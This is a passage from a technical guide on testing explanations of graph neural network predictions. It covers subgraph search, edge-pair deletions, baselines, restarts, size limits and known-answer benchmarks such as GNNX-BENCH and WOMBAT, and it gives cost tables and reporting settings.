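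They trained 11,200 networks in total, on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. Guidance from the reference explanations gave GATs positive scores in every case of their main comparison, from 0.01 to 10.6 per cent. But they trained on one range of the property, tested on the other three and reported only the best of the three scores, which makes positive results more likely. On one of the molecular datasets, some GINs did worse with guidance than without it.

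How explanations are turned into training guidance can also determine the score. On TRIANGLE, where the label depends on triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the extracted pattern, which was often a path of three nodes. Such a path occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as relevant and the guidance had no effect. The zeros therefore don't show that the explainers missed the triangles.

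More fundamentally, EGS tests whether an explanation identifies what causes the label in the data, not what the network uses. If a network classifies molecules as toxic based on their size, a faithful explanation has to show that, but training a new network to rely on size would probably make it generalise worse. An explainer that ignored the network and always returned the group of atoms that makes a molecule toxic would score higher. A low EGS can therefore come from a poor explainer or from a good one that has revealed a flaw in the network.

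## Testing how much an explanation depends on its assumptions

Suppose an explainer returns a few bonds of a 30-bond molecule as the reason for a prediction. To test how much this explanation depends on the explainer's simplifying assumptions, a user can relax one assumption at a time and check whether the selected bonds change. If the user changes the baseline and the size limit together, they can't tell which change produced a different explanation.

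Before starting, the user should choose which output to measure and decide how large a change in it matters. The user should also record the network's output on the explanation alone and on the graph with the explanation removed.

### What the tests cost

Most of the computing time is spent running the network. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) timed eight explainers on two-layer GCNs and GATs. Those that need only one forward and one backward pass took 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation. The table assumes that each run takes 0.01 seconds and that runs happen one after another. Its middle column uses the average size of the online discussion graphs in REDDIT-B, a dataset in *GNNX-BENCH*, and its last column uses a hypothetical transaction graph.

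| Search | Molecule, 30 bonds | Discussion, 498 edges | Transactions, 10,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletions | 30 runs, 0.3 s | 498 runs, 5 s | 10,000 runs, 100 s |
| Pair deletions | 435 runs, 4 s | 123,753 runs, 21 min | 50 million runs, 6 days |
| Subgraphs of 1–5 edges | 174,436 runs, 29 min | 2.5 × 10¹¹ runs, 80 years | 8 × 10¹⁷ runs, 260 million years |
| All subgraphs | 1.07 billion runs, 124 days | out of reach | out of reach |

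Running many small subgraphs in one batch would shorten these times. SubgraphX, a heuristic search, took about 26.5 hours to explain 435 Mutagenicity molecules in GNNX-BENCH, or 3.7 minutes each. Checking every subgraph of up to five bonds takes only about eight times as long, though the hardware differed.

For a molecule of this size, a user who wants an explanation with at most five bonds doesn't need to assume that edges are independent, fractional or connected, or to score them one at a time. The user still has to choose a question, a baseline and a size limit.

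Such a search isn't possible on the two larger graphs. The best substitute is to test every subset of a shortlist of the explainer's top-ranked edges. Ten edges have 1,024 subsets, which take about ten seconds, and 20 edges have about a million, which take just under three hours, though runs on a large graph may be slower. The result is exact within the shortlist, but it can't include an edge that the explainer ranked too low to be shortlisted.

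### Search every small subgraph

This test runs a different search with the explainer's original question and baseline. If it finds a subgraph that is no larger than the explanation but preserves the output clearly better, the explainer's search missed a better answer. In the four-edge example, a user whose explanation is {a, c, d}, with a score of 1, would find that {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} both score 2. The user should then discard the original explanation and report both alternatives.

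If no subgraph of up to five bonds preserves the output, the limit is too low. Raising it to six adds 593,775 runs, which take about 100 minutes.

An exhaustive search also tends to find flukes. Among 174,436 fragments, the model may give a few the right label only because they look nothing like the training data. A user can check for this by adding random parts of the molecule back to the best subgraph, and moving on to the next-best one if the label flips.

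For node predictions, the search can skip disconnected subgraphs without losing anything. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) describes how to list the connected ones by starting at the target node and adding one neighbouring edge at a time. The method uses a fixed order of edges to avoid visiting any subgraph twice. This can greatly reduce the number of subgraphs to check. For example, a chain of 30 edges has only 140 connected subgraphs of one to five edges.

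### Delete pairs of edges

The 30 single deletions and 435 pair deletions take about five seconds together. A strong interaction between two edges is a sign of trouble. If the edges are substitutes, the user should report them as alternatives. If they work together, an explanation that contains only one of them is probably incomplete. Deleting all 4,060 triples to catch groups of three substitutes takes only another 41 seconds.

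When there are too many pairs to try, symmetry can suggest where to start. In *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) looked for ways to rearrange a graph's nodes without changing its features or connections, and found at least one in 93.4 per cent of the 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset. A GNN processes two edges that such a rearrangement swaps identically, so gradient-based explainers must give them equal scores.

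But symmetry doesn't show whether one of the two edges is enough. In the four-edge example, a and b are symmetric, and so are c and d. Deleting the pairs shows that the prediction requires both a and b but only one of c and d.

### Change the baseline

To test how much an explanation depends on its baseline, the user runs the explainer again with average features instead of zeros, or with structural deletion instead of message suppression. The user then tests both explanations under both baselines. The result is worrying if the explanations select different edges and each does better under its own baseline. In that case, the user should choose the replacement that better fits the original question. If neither fits better, the user should report both explanations and the edges they share.

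Some networks can serve as controls because two ways of removing part of a graph must give the same output. In a GIN, deleting an edge is equivalent to suppressing its message. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) provides another control, a set of 14 molecular GNNs with weights set by hand so that each network detects one known chemical pattern. In these networks, an atom whose features are all zero neither sends nor receives messages, so zeroing an atom is equivalent to removing it. If a user's code gives different results for the two methods on either control, it probably contains a mistake.

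### Restart the explainer

GNNX-BENCH ran each explainer with three random seeds on the same trained GCN and compared the ten highest-scoring edges. It measured their overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both explanations divided by the number in either. The table averages the three comparisons between seeds. The second column gives the approximate overlap of two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size. RCExplainer, from 2021, looks for edges whose removal flips the prediction, and differs from Wang and colleagues' RC-Explainer.

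| Dataset | Random edges | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Proteins | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| MUTAG | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| AIDS | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

A similarity of 0.47 means two runs share about six of their ten edges, and 0.18 means they share about three. The high values on the AIDS dataset are less impressive because its molecules average only 16 bonds, so even random choices overlap a lot.

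GNNX-BENCH also found that explanation quality barely changed between seeds, and concluded that many predictions have several explanations of similar quality. Exact symmetry accounts for little of the disagreement between runs, since Xu, Tao and Tan found that only 0.4 per cent of the differing pairs of GNNExplainer runs were symmetric versions of each other. If restarts disagree, the user can run the network on each result, as described earlier, to separate real alternatives from failed searches.

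Nerini and colleagues restart the explainer until they have compared at least 30 pairs of explanations and the average similarity is either precise to within 0.05 or clearly above or below 0.5. This usually took 35 to 40 pairs. At 0.87 seconds per GNNExplainer run, 40 pairs, or 80 runs, take about 70 seconds.

They found GNNExplainer far more stable than GNNX-BENCH did, with edge similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. But they studied predictions about nodes and edges instead of whole graphs, and compared the weights of all edges in the computation graph. On their scale, even two masks with no edge in common score 0.29. A user who will look only at the top ten edges should compare only those.

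Stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness. In node classification, GNNExplainer's edge scores had a stability of 0.96, but at only 54 per cent of the steps did deleting edges in order of these scores lower the output faster than deleting them in random order. For Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, this share was 86 per cent.

GNNX-BENCH also tested the effect of changing the network by comparing explanations of the GCN with explanations of three other architectures. On Mutagenicity, the overlap between GNNExplainer's explanations was 0.42 to 0.43, hardly lower than between two runs on the same GCN, so most of the disagreement comes from the explainer. For RCExplainer, the overlap fell from 0.71–0.75 on the same GCN to 0.46–0.56 across architectures, which suggests that the architectures use partly different evidence.

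Even retraining the same architecture can change the explanation. Sahoo and Mishra compared the features that GRAFT selected for networks trained from different seeds. The overlap was 1.00 for GINs on Squirrel, a dataset of web pages, but 0.11 for GATs on the citation dataset CiteSeer. Someone explaining one deployed network can ignore this variation, but someone drawing conclusions about the data should retrain several times. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* trains a new GNN and a new explainer for each of ten seeds.

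### Allow disconnected explanations

For a prediction about a whole graph, the user can drop the requirement that the explanation be connected. If a disconnected subgraph of the same size preserves the output better, the connected explanation has left out evidence or used edges only to join separate parts. The user should then report the parts separately, as described earlier.

In a counterfactual explanation, a deletion can flip the label just by disconnecting the graph. On Mutagenicity, GNNX-BENCH found that only 70 of RCExplainer's counterfactuals were connected, compared with about 233 expected from the original data. None of CF²'s counterfactuals were connected, compared with about 207 expected. To check a particular flip, the user can delete other bonds that split the molecule into pieces of similar size. If those deletions also flip the label, the disconnection itself may be the cause,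 and the user can try changing an atom or a bond type instead.

Explainers that can also add edges are another option, but *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that none was consistently best at flipping labels, running quickly, making few and necessary edits, and staying close to the reference motif.

### Vary the size limit

All nine baseline explainers in *EiG-Search* (2024) need the user to set the explanation's size in advance. Once the edges are ranked, testing every size limit from one to 20 edges takes 20 runs, or 0.2 seconds.

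If the model's output moves further from the original as the explanation grows, the explainer's scores may not reflect how the edges interact. GNNX-BENCH found that PGExplainer's larger explanations on MUTAG sometimes preserved fewer labels than its smaller ones. When this happens, searching small subgraphs directly is a better next step than raising the size limit further.

The limit can also cause a problem by splitting a group of tied edges. Xu, Tao and Tan studied 25 MUTAG molecules that each have two interchangeable NO₂ groups. Integrated Gradients gave both groups the same total score, but in six molecules, the explanation included only one of the groups when limited to ten edges. In all six, swapping in the other group gave the same output. Depending on the dataset, 19.5 to 39.8 per cent of the limits from one to 20 split a set of symmetric edges.

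Restarts can't reveal this problem if the software always breaks ties by edge-list order. That rule gave a perfect stability of 1, while choosing at random between equivalent explanations gave 0.80. A better test is to shuffle the edge list, which doesn't change the graph. Shuffling changed the explanation for up to 10.6 per cent of symmetric graphs and for none of the others. If the explanation changes, the user should report the whole tied group. On MUTAG, reporting the whole group added only 0.43 edges on average.

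### Try the explainer on a problem with a known answer

Comparisons of explainers give different results across tasks and networks, as He and colleagues note, so published rankings can't replace these tests. A user can learn more by running the same explainer on a problem with a known answer.

GraphSHAP-IQ can compute exact Shapley values and interactions if the output layer is linear. At 0.01 seconds per run, this would take about 77 seconds for the 30-atom molecule discussed earlier. Muschalik and colleagues compared sampling methods with exact values on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes, giving every method the same number of runs. The accuracy of the sampling methods varied even with enough runs for GraphSHAP-IQ to be exact.

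WOMBAT provides known answers for explainers that rank atoms. Matuszek and colleagues built each of their 14 networks with two different output steps. One takes a maximum over all atoms, and the other combines the atoms through a smoother formula. Both versions classified millions of test molecules without an error. The table counts the patterns for which an explainer ranked every atom of the pattern above every other atom, in every positive molecule tested:

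| Explainer | Maximum | Smoother formula |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Shapley value sampling | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| GNNExplainer | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| PGExplainer | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| SubgraphX | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

This standard is strict because one misplaced atom in thousands of molecules counts as a failure. But even by average accuracy, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did no better than random on most patterns. The results for Integrated Gradients show that an explanation can depend on how a network computes a rule, even when the labels are the same. Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that these failures are equally common in other architectures. But if an explainer fails on a known network similar to the user's own, the user should try a different explainer before interpreting its answer.

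### What to report

Naming the explainer isn't enough for someone else to reproduce an explanation. The original GNNExplainer code keeps tied edges together, for example, whereas PyTorch Geometric's version takes the top k edges and may split them. A report should include any test that changed the answer, along with both answers, and should state these settings:

| Setting | Example for a 30-bond molecule |
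|---|---|
| Question | Which bonds are enough to keep the probability of "mutagenic" within 0.05 of its original value? |
| Candidate set | Any set of up to five bonds, connected or not |
| Baseline | Structural deletion of bonds, with all atom features unchanged |
| Distribution over masks | One independent probability per bond, starting near 0.5 |
| Rounding rule | The five highest weights, leaving out any tied group that doesn't fit |
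| Restarts | Ten, with the overlap of the selected bonds and the network's output for each |
| Metric | Fall in the probability of the predicted class when only the explanation remains, with both directions of each bond treated as one edge |
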